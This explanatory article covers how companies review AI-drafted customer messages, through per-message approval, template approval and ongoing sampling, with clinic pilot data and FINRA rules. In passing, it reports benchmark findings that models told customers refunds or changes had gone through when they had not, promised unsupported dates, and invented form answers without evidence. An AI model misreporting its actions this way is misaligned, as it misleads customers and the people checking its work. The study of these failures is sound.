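# Human review of AI-written customer messages: approval before use, continuous sampling and automation complacency

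## How AI-written customer messages are drafted and checked

In human review of AI-written customer messages, a person checks text that an AI system has written for a customer, either before or soon after the customer receives it. Companies use large language models (programs trained on very large collections of writing to generate text) to answer questions about orders, refunds, bookings and accounts. Clinics use them to reply to patients, and brokers use them to write to clients. The text is fluent whether or not it is correct, and the reviewer is supposed to catch errors that a customer usually cannot detect.

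There are three main views on where the human reviewer belongs. The first is that a person should approve each message, or the standard wording behind it, before anyone receives it. The second is that the company should send messages without waiting for approval and have people read a share of them for as long as the system runs. The third is that a rule, a classifier or a second AI model should automatically check every message and block or flag some of them, and people should handle only the exceptions.

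### A refund request, from question to reply

A customer might write to an online shop that her kettle arrived cracked and ask for her money back. Companies handle such requests differently, but the simulated support desk in Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026), a test of AI checkers, follows a typical procedure. The AI system verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy for that item and checks whether the order qualifies. If it does, the system refunds exactly the authorised amount; otherwise, it passes the case to a person. It then writes a reply, which may state only what it found in the earlier steps and remains a draft until a person or a system sends it.

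*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the home-rental company Airbnb drafts replies to customers with AI. Software retrieves the relevant policies and reservation details, a model writes two alternative replies, and a human support agent decides whether to adopt one before a reply goes to the customer. In the pilot, 40 agents handled more than 5,000 cases on a messaging channel that allowed hours for a reply, which is more time than live chat allows.

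A person can check the kettle reply at three points:

- Before any customer writes in, someone can approve the template, the wording that the company reuses across many messages with fields that change from one customer to the next. This is first-use approval.
- Once the draft exists, someone can read it before it goes out. If a person does this for every draft, the company has per-message approval, as in Airbnb's pilot.
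- After sending, reviewers can read a selected share of messages, month after month. This is continuous sampling. A fault found this way comes too late for the customer who received it, though the company can write to her again and repair the cause.

Actual arrangements do not always fit one of these. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, that answered standard questions live while a worker supervised. Software flagged chats that seemed to be going wrong, and the worker could also step in unprompted, but nobody approved each reply. Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, goes further. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that replies on its own and hands the conversation to a person when its confidence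 is low. Nubank does much of its checking before release, when it tests each new version of the system's instructions on real or simulated conversations.

A useful review depends on what the reviewer can see as well as when she looks. In Mohammadi's simulated desk, the AI system can issue a refund without checking eligibility and write exactly the same reply as if it had checked. Four of the six kinds of fault that Mohammadi planted left the reply unchanged. A reviewer who sees only the customer's question and the draft cannot find such a fault, however carefully she reads. She also needs the order record and a log of the system's steps.

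### Fixed templates, filled fields and generated replies

The simplest customer message is a fixed template, such as "We have received your refund request and will reply within two working days." Ordinary software fills in the name and order number. Support departments used templates long before language models. Taobao's staff, for example, followed decision trees with predefined responses for common situations. First-use approval suits a fixed template because the customer reads the same text that the reviewer approved.

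Other templates leave fields for a model to fill, such as the reason for a refusal or a summary of the complaint. Approval of these templates covers the fixed text but not what the model writes in the fields. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what models do with a field that they have no honest way to fill. The models were given 20 support tickets without call transcripts, and a form that required the customer's sentiment, main complaints and a representative quotation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 entered a sentiment in all 20 trials, although it had only details such as the ticket's priority and the number of earlier contacts. When the form offered an "insufficient evidence" option, the model chose it every time. Three Claude models refused to fill in the form without evidence. All four models completed it correctly when they had the transcript.

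Even with the option, nine smaller open-weight models invented answers in 60 to 100% of trials in a parallel test on social media posts. Usman's forms were internal records, not letters to customers, and newer models may behave better. The same design problem still applies to customer letters, because a template with a required field and no permitted way to leave it blank makes the model more likely to invent an answer.

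In a fully generated reply, the model composes the whole message, so there is no approved wording to compare it with. Nubank's replies fall between this and a template. Its staff write "macros", which are ready-made responses for common situations. The model then adapts and condenses them, so the customer reads different wording from the macro, which someone may well have approved.

### Repeated errors and single errors

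If the shop's refund template gives customers 60 days to return a kettle but the policy allows 30, every customer who receives the template will get the wrong deadline, unless someone reads it carefully enough to catch the mistake before it is first used.

A model can invent a delivery date for one customer, while its next reply from the same template may be correct. Approving the template cannot prevent this, because the error did not exist when the reviewer read the template. A person or an automated check has to look at the individual message to find it.

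Current models sometimes make false claims or unsupported promises in the messages they write. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on office tasks in a simulated company, including requests for refunds, credits and delivery dates. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 290 contained a false claim, such as saying that a refund had been approved or a file received when it had not. Another error, found in 93 runs, was promising a date or a credit that no record supported. Typically, the company's system refused a change, and the model then told the customer or a colleague that the change had gone through. Most of the messages with errors read like competent customer service. Sadon and colleagues built the tasks to provoke errors, so these counts are a poor guide to how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

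An error can also repeat without any template. In one of the tasks, the model's instructions forbid it to tell a customer that the company has denied a refund and require it to write that the request is with Finance, although nobody sent the request there. A model that follows these instructions will give every refused customer the same false account in slightly different words. A reviewer who reads one of these drafts sees a plausible sentence, but the error is obvious to someone who reads the instructions or checks with Finance.

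### What an error can cost

The best-known legal case about a chatbot's reply to a customer concerns a refund. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website to look into bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline gave no bereavement fares once travel was complete. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduced fare within a week of booking the first. Air Canada refused the refund, though a representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

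In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and found that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it appears on a static page or comes from a chatbot. The customer had no duty to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

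No person reviewed that reply before Moffatt read it, so the case shows the consequences of an error rather than a failure of review. It is also uncertain whether AI wrote the reply, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. If the reply was a fixed script, anyone who asked the same question could have received the same wrong answer, and one check by someone who knew the fare rules might have prevented all of these errors.

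### Counting what a reviewer catches

If a company sends 10,000 AI-written messages a month and 2% are faulty, it sends 200 faulty messages and 9,800 sound ones. These numbers are illustrative, and the 2% may well be too low, because the models in Airbnb's study scored between 0.85 and 0.88 out of 1 on a measure of factual accuracy and adherence to policy.

Suppose a reviewer reads every draft before it goes out and stops 140 of the faulty ones, along with 98 that have no faults.

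| | Reviewer stops | Reviewer lets through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faulty drafts | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Sound drafts | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| All drafts | 238 | 9,762 | 10,000 |

The catch rate is the share of faulty messages a reviewer sees and correctly stops or marks as faulty: 140 of 200, or 70% (a figure chosen for the example, not a measured one). The escape rate is the share of all messages that reach customers with an error in them: 60 of 10,000, or 0.6%. When a reviewer reads everything before sending, and someone corrects each faulty draft properly, the two are linked simply:

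escape rate = fault rate × (1 − catch rate) = 2% × 30% = 0.6%

If reviewers read messages only after they are sent, any fault they catch has already reached the customer. Catching it lowers the escape rate only if the company uses the finding to prevent later errors.

A false alarm is a sound message that the reviewer wrongly stops. The false-alarm rate in the table is only 1% (98 of 9,800), but because sound drafts outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1, false alarms make up about two in five of the drafts the reviewer stops. A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. For example, one small model that Mohammadi tried as an automated checker flagged 99% of the faulty cases, but it also flagged all 100 clean ones.

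### How reviewers come to miss errors

Four terms describe ways in which a capable person can let a faulty message through, and writers on the subject often run them together.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. For example, a reviewer sees that a draft does not match the order record but approves the draft anyway.

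Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate and the stakes warrant. Unlike in automation bias, the reviewer never weighs the contrary evidence, for example because she did not open the order record that contradicts the message.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare events as they spend longer watching for them. It depends on time spent watching, so it can affect even a reviewer who distrusts the AI.

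People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, which is called the prevalence effect. The effect depends on how rare faults are, not on how long the reviewer has been working, so it can appear at the start of a shift.

The literature separates automation bias from complacency less clearly. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses automation bias for over-reliance on automated output generally, including problems that people overlook because a system did not flag them. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026), which is about service staff, defines AI complacency as intentional neglect of checking. This is narrower than the usual sense, since a busy reviewer can check too little without deciding to. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier experiments and found that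 complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

Researchers also sort the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. For example, a reviewer approves a draft with an invented delivery date because the automated check did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the automated output without verifying it, or despite conflicting information. For example, a reviewer sends a draft that confirms a refund even though the order record shows none.

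*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that produced both kinds of error. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map in a flight simulation, some of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while those who never had it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Participants followed it an average of 3.92 times, although they knew that the instruments were always right. Yet they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%.

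The aid still helped overall, with students responding correctly about 89% of the time with it and 84% without it. Pressing buttons under time pressure is very different from reading email as a support agent, so Skitka's error rates should not be applied to customer messages. But the experiment is evidence against the assumption that reviewers who know the AI makes mistakes will therefore check its work.

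## The case for approval before a message or template is used

Some errors do harm as soon as the customer reads the message. A shop that wrongly promises a refund can pay it and fix the wording, but a patient who reads the wrong dose may take it that evening, and an investor may sell shares because of a sentence that nobody at the brokerage checked. Privacy breaches are the clearest example. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on messages from patients aged 12 to 17 and the adults with access to their accounts. In two cases, the model included confidential information that nobody had asked for. Those drafts were not sent, but if a parent had received one, a correction the next day would not have helped the teenager. The review also covers an experiment with 100 invented messages from cancer patients,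 in which about 7% of the AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

Approval in advance also makes a particular person answerable for the message. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) studied doctors at UC San Diego Health whose AI-assisted replies ended, by default, with a line naming the doctor who had "reviewed and edited" the text. The patient then knows whom to ask, and the doctor has a personal stake in reading the draft properly before sending it. The line is weaker as proof of review, because the software adds it. One draft reproduced in the paper already included the line and a name. Naming a reviewer does not relieve the company of liability, however. Air Canada was liable for its chatbot's answer although no employee had approved it, and US brokerage firms are responsible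 for their messages whether a person or an AI system wrote them.

The third argument concerns scale. If a refund template with a wrong deadline reaches 3,000 customers, the shop must write 3,000 corrections and may have to accept 3,000 late returns. Checking the template carefully beforehand takes far less work. San Diego's doctors typically spent about half a minute on a message before they began to reply, and at that pace reading 10,000 drafts takes about 83 hours. Even if a company's best expert spends a full hour checking a template against the policy, that is a small fraction of the time.

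These arguments support both approving every message and approving a text before its first use. Clinics have the most published experience with the first practice, and US brokers work under the clearest rule for the second.

### Clinics that review every draft

Patients in the United States and elsewhere write to their doctors through portals, secure websites linked to their medical records. Since 2023, several health systems have used AI to draft the replies. All seven live studies in Hu and colleagues' review used OpenAI's GPT-4 inside Epic's medical records software.

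*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked at Stanford. A model smaller than GPT-4 first sorted each message as general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, and the software added the patient's message, details such as age and allergies, and the last clinic note. GPT-4 then wrote a draft, which the clinician saw next to the patient's message. One button let the clinician start from the draft, and another from a blank reply.

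Three later studies followed similar systems elsewhere. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) covered nine clinics in Colorado. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) analysed the logs of 75 staff at a New York health system. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, where the software required users to open a draft as a reply before they could send it.

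| Health system | Period | Replies started from the draft | Time |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Stanford | July–August 2023 | 20% | No significant change in reading or writing |
| UC San Diego | Mid-2023 | – | Reading up 21.8%; no significant change in writing |
| Colorado | September 2023–March 2024 | 12% of drafts | – |
| New York | October 2023–August 2024 | 19.4% | Median 331 seconds with a draft, 355 without |
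| Groningen | March–June 2024 | 58% | Median 153 seconds with a draft, 157 without (not significant) |

In most places, clinicians ignored most of the drafts. The average Stanford clinician answered 59 messages that had drafts available and used fewer than nine of the drafts. Use ranged from 11% among primary-care nurses to 44% among clinical pharmacists. Hu and colleagues put average use across the pilots at no more than 20%, though their table lists 35.8% for the last stage of one study, after nurses joined it.

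Groningen seems to be only a partial exception. Clinicians there started 529 replies from a draft, but only 227 of these, about a quarter of all 919 replies, matched the draft by more than a tenth on the hospital's main measure of word overlap. Clinicians kept most of the draft in those replies. The measure may exaggerate how much they discarded in the others, which still had a fairly high median of 0.58 out of 1 on a second overlap score.

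Clinicians who used drafts usually changed them. In one pilot in Hu and colleagues' review, physicians used 17.5% of the drafts, but only 2.6% with little or no editing. If both figures are shares of all drafts, physicians sent about one in seven of the drafts they used more or less as the model wrote them. In Colorado, only five of the 43 doctors and other senior clinicians who answered a survey agreed that drafts rarely needed significant edits. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts up to September 2025, describes a "near-universal need for clinician edits before sending". It draws on many of the same pilots, so it adds little independent evidence.

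The edits could be substantial. In one of the San Diego examples, a patient wrote about knee and elbow pain, and the draft suggested that an x-ray or physiotherapy might be necessary. The doctor kept the opening sentence about the knee, explained that an x-ray was unlikely to reveal much without an acute injury, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first. In another, the draft offered to prescribe a higher dose of a drug. The doctor kept the good wishes about the holiday weekend and the trip to Thailand but replaced the offer with a question about side effects. Tai-Seale and colleagues chose these examples, so they show that at least some doctors were reading for content, but not how often doctors made such changes.

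### Where the time went

Hospitals introduced the drafts largely to save time, but on the whole the drafts did not do so. In the San Diego study, which had a comparison group of 70 doctors without drafts, reading took 21.8% longer with drafts and replies were 17.9% longer. Writing time fell by 5.9%, which could easily be chance.

In the Groningen figures, clinicians who kept a good part of the draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 for those who started from a blank reply. But they had already spent 53 seconds reading, compared with 34, so reading the draft took up the time they saved in writing.

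The most favourable result comes from New York, where staff replied about 7% faster when they used a draft. But staff chose which drafts to use, and may have used them for easier messages. The comparison also excludes the time they spent looking at drafts they did not use. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often used up the time saved.

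Clinicians still found the drafts a relief. In a five-week pilot at Stanford, a score for the mental load of handling messages fell from 61 to 47 out of 100 among the 73 people who answered surveys before and after. Some of that drop may be due to novelty, since the pilot was short and had no comparison group.

The extra reading time supports the case for approval, because reviewers check a draft by reading it. It is less welcome to a company that adopted AI drafts to cut costs. If approving a draft takes about as long as writing the reply, the most obvious way to save money is to have reviewers read faster.

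### An estimate from 146,000 conversations

The pilots recorded how often clinicians used drafts but mostly gave only a rough idea of how much clinicians changed them. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated the amount of editing from past correspondence. The Dartmouth team collected 146,000 exchanges from a rural health system's portal, each with a patient's message and a clinician's written reply. They used about 144,000 to train models and drew their test messages from the rest.

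For each test message, the team compared an AI draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence. They counted a match when a sentence in the reply had a counterpart in the draft. The clinician would have had to add any unmatched sentences from the reply and delete any left over in the draft. The team used these counts to calculate the share of the draft she could keep and the share of her reply that the draft already contained. They combined the two shares into one score using the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low unless both shares are high.

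The best commercial model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with the eight themes that clinicians' replies tend to cover. A clinician could have kept 20% of its draft, which would have supplied 43% of her reply. The combined score was 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% cut in editing. A small model trained on the Dartmouth data did about as well.

Nobody edited any drafts in this study, and the estimate assumes that a clinician would edit each one until it matched the reply she would have written alone. After reading a decent draft, she may settle for a different answer. She would then edit less than the estimate implies, and the draft would have influenced her judgement, for better or worse.

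Seegmiller and colleagues also compared three clinicians' replies to the same 40 messages, scoring one clinician's reply as if it were a draft for another. The score was 0.24, so a competent colleague's draft would have saved no more editing than the best model's. Much of the editing therefore probably reflects differences in how doctors write and advise, and is weak evidence that the drafts are wrong. Similarly, when nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery in *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), a dominant kind of edit was adapting a generally accurate answer to local practice.

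The drafts did have one systematic weakness. With no special prompting, the small models asked about symptoms in only 2% of drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. They gave medical assessments instead, in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested adjusting her diet, while a physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Omissions like this are awkward for reviewers, who have no text to correct and must think of the missing question themselves, much as if they were writing from scratch.

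### Whether heavy editing means careful review

Clinicians in the clinics passed over most drafts, rewrote many of the rest and took longer to read when a draft was present. This counts against a common objection to per-message approval, that reviewers will approve whatever appears in front of them, at least in its strong form. The clinicians also seem to have chosen sensibly. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker counted 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 among the 1,438 they did not. Clinicians tended not to use drafts with another patient's data or the wrong name in the greeting.

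Even so, how often clinicians use or edit drafts is a poor measure of how many errors they catch. A clinician who chooses the blank reply may not have read the draft, and a doctor who rewrites four sentences for tone can still leave a wrong dose in the fifth. Only studies that plant known errors in drafts can measure what clinicians miss.

The result is also hard to carry over to customer service. The clinicians were professionals who could have written the reply themselves, had the patient's record to hand and would have to answer for bad advice. A support agent may know less about the product than the drafting system can draw on, and her employer may count how many replies she sends in an hour. If her screen makes it quick to approve a draft and slow to write from a blank page, she has much less reason to start again. The evidence from the clinics is that people can resist AI drafts under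 favourable conditions, but the portal studies cannot establish how far support agents do so.

The figures on live use also come from models of 2023 and 2024, whose drafts clinicians often had good reason to reject. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had produced them. On a four-point scale of editing effort, where lower means less editing, Epic's drafts averaged 2.38 and those from two newer systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 1.4. Those two models are now well behind the best. As drafts improve, clinicians will presumably use more of them and change less, often rightly. The low use that now looks like independent judgement will then disappear, and the pilots offer no evidence about how carefully people read drafts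 that are nearly always good.

### Approval before first use: the brokerage rule

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokerage firms, decides who must check a message mainly by how many people will get it. Under FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, a "retail communication" is any written message that a firm makes available to more than 25 retail investors (roughly, members of the public rather than institutions) within any 30 calendar days. An "appropriately qualified registered principal", a supervisor registered with FINRA for the role, must approve each one before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first.

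At 25 recipients or fewer, the same text is correspondence, and the firm may set its own procedures for reviewing it. A broker who emails a note about a bond fund to 25 clients may not need approval in advance, depending on those procedures, but sending it to a 26th client within the month requires a principal's approval. The number of recipients affects only who must review the note and when, not what the broker may write. FINRA (2026) explains in a notice on the rule that every communication must be fair and balanced, and none may contain false, exaggerated or misleading claims.

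Any exact number would be arbitrary, but the principle behind this one matches the argument from scale. A principal's time is expensive, and an hour of it protects more people when more people will read the text. The requirement also depends on content. A message that makes no investment recommendation and promotes no product or service does not need a principal's prior approval, however many people receive it. Posts in interactive online forums are also exempt because conversation there happens in real time.

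In addition to internal approval, new firms must file widely distributed retail communications, such as the text of a public website, with FINRA at least 10 days before first use. This requirement lasts for their first year of membership, but the period in which they actually file is often shorter because the year starts on the date of membership. Over the past three years, about 60% of first-year filers waited at least 91 business days before they filed anything. A company that plans a period of closer review for a new AI system should start that period when the first message goes out.

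FINRA's filings also provide rare data on how often first-use approval misses problems. Established firms, too, must file some material before publication, including fund advertisements with rankings or performance comparisons that the firm has published itself. Firms made 1,315 such filings from 2023 to 2025, and 176 of them, about 13%, did not comply with the rules. A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, so a qualified person had already read and passed these advertisements. FINRA considers 13% relatively low. The requirements are technical, and a breach is not necessarily a false statement, so the figure should not be applied to refund templates. But it does suggest that a single approver, even a qualified one with a legal duty to check, is not enough to make a template safe.

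FINRA accepts that firms find the approval requirement hard to apply to AI-generated text, partly because the standard depends on how widely a message is distributed and partly because AI writes so quickly and in such volume. For example, a brokerage's AI system might answer questions about the same fund from 40 clients in a month, each time in different words. It is unclear whether those answers are one retail communication or 40 pieces of correspondence, and when the system writes the first answer, nobody knows how many more will follow. In July 2026, FINRA proposed letting firms decide, according to risk, which retail communications need approval in advance.

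### What a first approval cannot cover

When the wording varies from message to message, a company can still approve the instructions that produce it. Before the Groningen hospital's pilot, a team of medical and technical experts wrote a prompt for each category of message and tested every version on at least 20 old messages per category. Clinicians judged the results for correctness, harm and usefulness, and were satisfied after three to six rounds. Six other physicians then tested the system for three months in a dummy environment before the hospital finalised the prompts for everyone. The early rounds revealed at least one error that might have recurred for months, in which the model rendered the Dutch for "hearing loss" as "no ears".

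Tests like this find frequent errors far more reliably than rare ones. If a prompt produces a faulty reply 2% of the time, there is about a 67% chance (0.98^20) that 20 test messages will include no faulty replies. A team would need about 150 messages for a 95% chance of seeing one, and someone would still have to recognise it. Groningen kept review of every message mandatory after its testing, which seems right for medical advice.

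A second gap is that template approval can't catch errors in the values inserted later. The person who approves "Dear [name], your refund of [amount] is on its way" can't know that the system will one day insert another customer's name. The wrong names and wrong patients' data in the portal drafts were errors of this kind. She can still check how each field gets its value before approving the template, and insist on an option like "insufficient evidence" in Usman's tests for when no value is available.

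An approved template can also become wrong when the facts it describes change. If the shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, a refund template that gives the old period is now false, even though nobody has edited it. The approval record still accurately shows what the approver read. This may be the most dangerous gap in practice, because the people who change prices and policies are often not the people who maintain the templates.

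A new model or prompt can alter every message at once. In Colorado, English and colleagues revised the prompt during the project so that the model also received the assessment and plan from the patient's last visit. Some drafts became more useful. One reminded a patient with menopause symptoms to continue the plant-based diet suggested in her last visit note. But the change also gave the model a new source of mistakes, such as advice the doctor had since withdrawn, and approving the earlier prompt would not have protected against them.

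### Fresh approval after defined changes

Supporters of first-use approval can reasonably address the last two gaps by letting the approval lapse when something relevant changes. FINRA's rules contain a small version of this. A principal need not approve a retail communication that FINRA has already reviewed and found acceptable, provided nobody has "materially altered" it.

That test looks at the text alone. For AI-written messages, a company would need to define material changes more broadly, so that a fresh approval is due after:

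- any edit to the fixed wording that could change its meaning;
- a change to a price, deadline or policy that the text mentions or relies on;
- a new field, or a new source of data for an existing one;
- a new model version or an edited prompt;
- use of the text for a kind of customer or request that the approver did not consider.

Such a list works only if somebody notices the change. For policies, this requires a record of which templates depend on which policy, so that the person who shortens the return period can see that 14 templates mention it. Suppliers' software changes can be harder to track, since a supplier may update a model without drawing attention to it. An expiry date on every approval is crude, but it limits how long an unnoticed change can do harm.

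The form of approval should also depend on what changed. After an edit to fixed wording, someone can read the new text. After a change of model, there may be no new text to read, so the approver has to run the system again on a set of old messages and compare the replies, much as Groningen did before launch. Neither check helps with an error that occurs in only one message, so there is still a case for reading each message before it goes out when such an error could do serious harm.

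Strict triggers also discourage improvement. In New York, refining the prompts raised the use of drafts from 12% to 20%, and Colorado's team kept revising its prompt in response to complaints. Groningen kept its prompts fixed, which gave approvers something stable to approve, but every specialty had to use the same ones, and the share of replies that started from a draft ranged from 21% in oncology to 100% in orthopaedics. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues recommend separate prompts for each specialty. With 14 specialties and four categories of message, approvers would have to approve 56 prompts, and approve them again each time the model changed.

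## The case for sampling messages continuously

An approval that lapses when a price, policy or model changes protects customers only if somebody notices the change. With continuous sampling, reviewers who read a few hundred of last week's messages see what customers actually received, including the effects of changes that nobody reported. If a shop shortened its return period but forgot to update the refund template, its messages would still include the old deadline. A reviewer checking against the current policy would find the error as soon as the sample included one of them.

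The more familiar argument for sampling is volume. A company that sends 10,000 messages a month might just be able to afford to have someone read them all at half a minute each, but one that sends a million would need about 52 full-time readers. Both companies, however, would need a sample of about the same size to detect a given fault rate.

Sampling also lets the company estimate the share of messages that are faulty now, which it cannot do from template approvals or a complaints log. An approval records what a reviewer thought of the wording on the day she read it. Complaints come only from customers who notice a mistake, and a customer who is wrongly told she has no right to a refund may well believe it. Reviewers who approve every draft could produce the same figure by recording each fault they found, but the company would be paying them to read every message when a few per cent would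 be enough for the estimate.

FINRA, which regulates US brokers, already expects something similar. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary of FINRA's annual guidance, lists reviewing prompts and outputs over time, keeping logs of both, and tracking which version of a model the firm used. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), reads the same guidance as a warning against a "set-it-and-forget-it mindset". Tracking versions helps reviewers trace faults. If the fault rate doubles in the second week of March and the supplier changed the model on the 8th, reviewers can check that change first.

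With sampling, customers receive most faulty messages before anyone has checked them. That is tolerable for a parcel update but hard to defend for a drug dose, so a sensible policy would require advance approval for some messages and sample the rest. FINRA has proposed roughly this approach for brokers.

### FINRA's plan to end mandatory approval

On 9 July 2026, in Regulatory Notice 26-14, FINRA asked for comment on dropping the rule that a principal must approve each retail communication before use. Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210 Focusing on Modernizing Supervision and Review* (2026) calls it one of the most significant efforts in over a decade to modernise how brokers review and supervise communications.

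Under the proposal, each firm would write its own procedures to decide which categories of message need a principal's approval in advance. If those procedures let some messages go out unapproved, the firm would have to train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and carry out surveillance and follow-up to make sure staff comply. It would also have to keep evidence of all this for FINRA. Research reports for retail investors would still need approval before use, and the ban on false or misleading claims would still apply to every message.

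Several of FINRA's reasons concern AI. One is that, as described earlier, it is hard to tell which standard applies to AI-written text. A chatbot's answers may count as retail communications, correspondence or institutional communications, depending on what they contain and who reads them. Classification would matter much less if all three had similar standards. Commenters had also told FINRA that requiring a person to approve messages fits badly with firms' extensive use of AI to review and approve them. FINRA accepts that AI tools can form part of a firm's supervision, provided that the firm vets, tests and monitors them.

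To decide which messages need approval first, firms would consider at least eight factors:

- how complex the product or service is, and how well the firm or its representative knows it;
- the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the message;
- whether the message makes a recommendation or promotes something the firm sells;
- whether it promotes a product from an affiliate or another third party;
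- whether it appears to be tailored to a particular audience or person;
- whether it contains performance data, rankings or comparisons;
- the medium and the method of distribution;
- any history of problems with messages about the same product or service, or sent by the same method.

The list has no weights, and it is not always obvious whether a factor raises or lowers the risk. For example, an AI system tailors almost every reply to one person. That could raise the risk, because the client may take the reply as personal advice, or lower it, because nobody else will read it.

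FINRA expects the change to save principals' time, mainly at firms that produce a lot of material. Any firm could still approve everything if that is cheaper or suits it better. FINRA concedes that some messages may get less oversight but expects no "material loss of investor protections".

### What FINRA found in 177,000 filings

The notice's economic assessment contains evidence on approval that is not used in its argument. From 2023 to 2025, 593 firms sent FINRA 177,399 retail communications that the rules required them to file, and FINRA's staff reviewed each one. The staff found noncompliance in 10% of the 172,898 communications filed after first use and 24% of the 4,501 filed before first use. In the first group alone, principals had approved about 17,000 communications that the staff later found noncompliant.

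Most of the gap between 24% and 10% comes from which firms were filing. Firms in their first year of membership made 1,295 of the early filings, and 889 of those, or 69%, did not comply. Among the other firms' early filings, about 6% failed, which is lower than the rate for material already in use. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether it is better to check material before or after it is used.

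These figures strengthen the earlier evidence that one approval is not enough. A second reader found problems in about one in ten approved texts, though FINRA's count includes technical breaches. The 69% figure for new firms is a reason to check any new sender closely at first, including a new AI system.

The main weakness of checking afterwards is delay, as FINRA's own reviews show. In 2023 its staff took an average of 38 business days to review a filing made after first use, and in 2025 they took 15. A firm generally has ten business days from first use to file, so even at the 2025 average a misleading advertisement could run for five weeks before the firm heard from FINRA. FINRA proposes to let firms file some fund advertisements after first use instead of before, and it acknowledges that more investors may then act on false information before anyone corrects it. It considers the risk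 low, partly because its reviews have become faster.

The volume argument is also weaker for most brokers than it appears from the total. The average firm made 299 filings over the three years, but the median firm made eight. Filings are only part of what a firm sends, but a principal with a handful of advertisements to approve each year can read them all.

### What the comment letters ask about sampling

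Some people who do this work support the proposal. Drawing on experience as a senior advertising supervisor at the brokerage Osaic, Mannello wrote in *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* that messages with very different risks often get the same review. The more pointed comments come from writers who also favour the change but cannot tell what FINRA would accept.

Matt Collins points out that keeping every message is different from reviewing it. A firm might keep every message and read a sample, but the notice does not explain how FINRA would judge whether the sample was adequate. Collins also asks whether a firm must review every message to sort them by risk, or may rely on a documented sampling method. If it must review every message, the proposal saves very little.

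Jaime Arroyave, who built systems for archiving and supervising messages at a brokerage, objects that the notice repeatedly requires "reasonably designed" procedures without defining a baseline, so firms may learn FINRA's interpretation only when it disciplines them. Arroyave wants worked examples, and also points out in the letter that firms depend on outside suppliers to capture messages from each new platform. However large the sample, reviewers can't check messages that the archive never received, so a sample can look sound even when there are faulty messages on a channel that was never connected.

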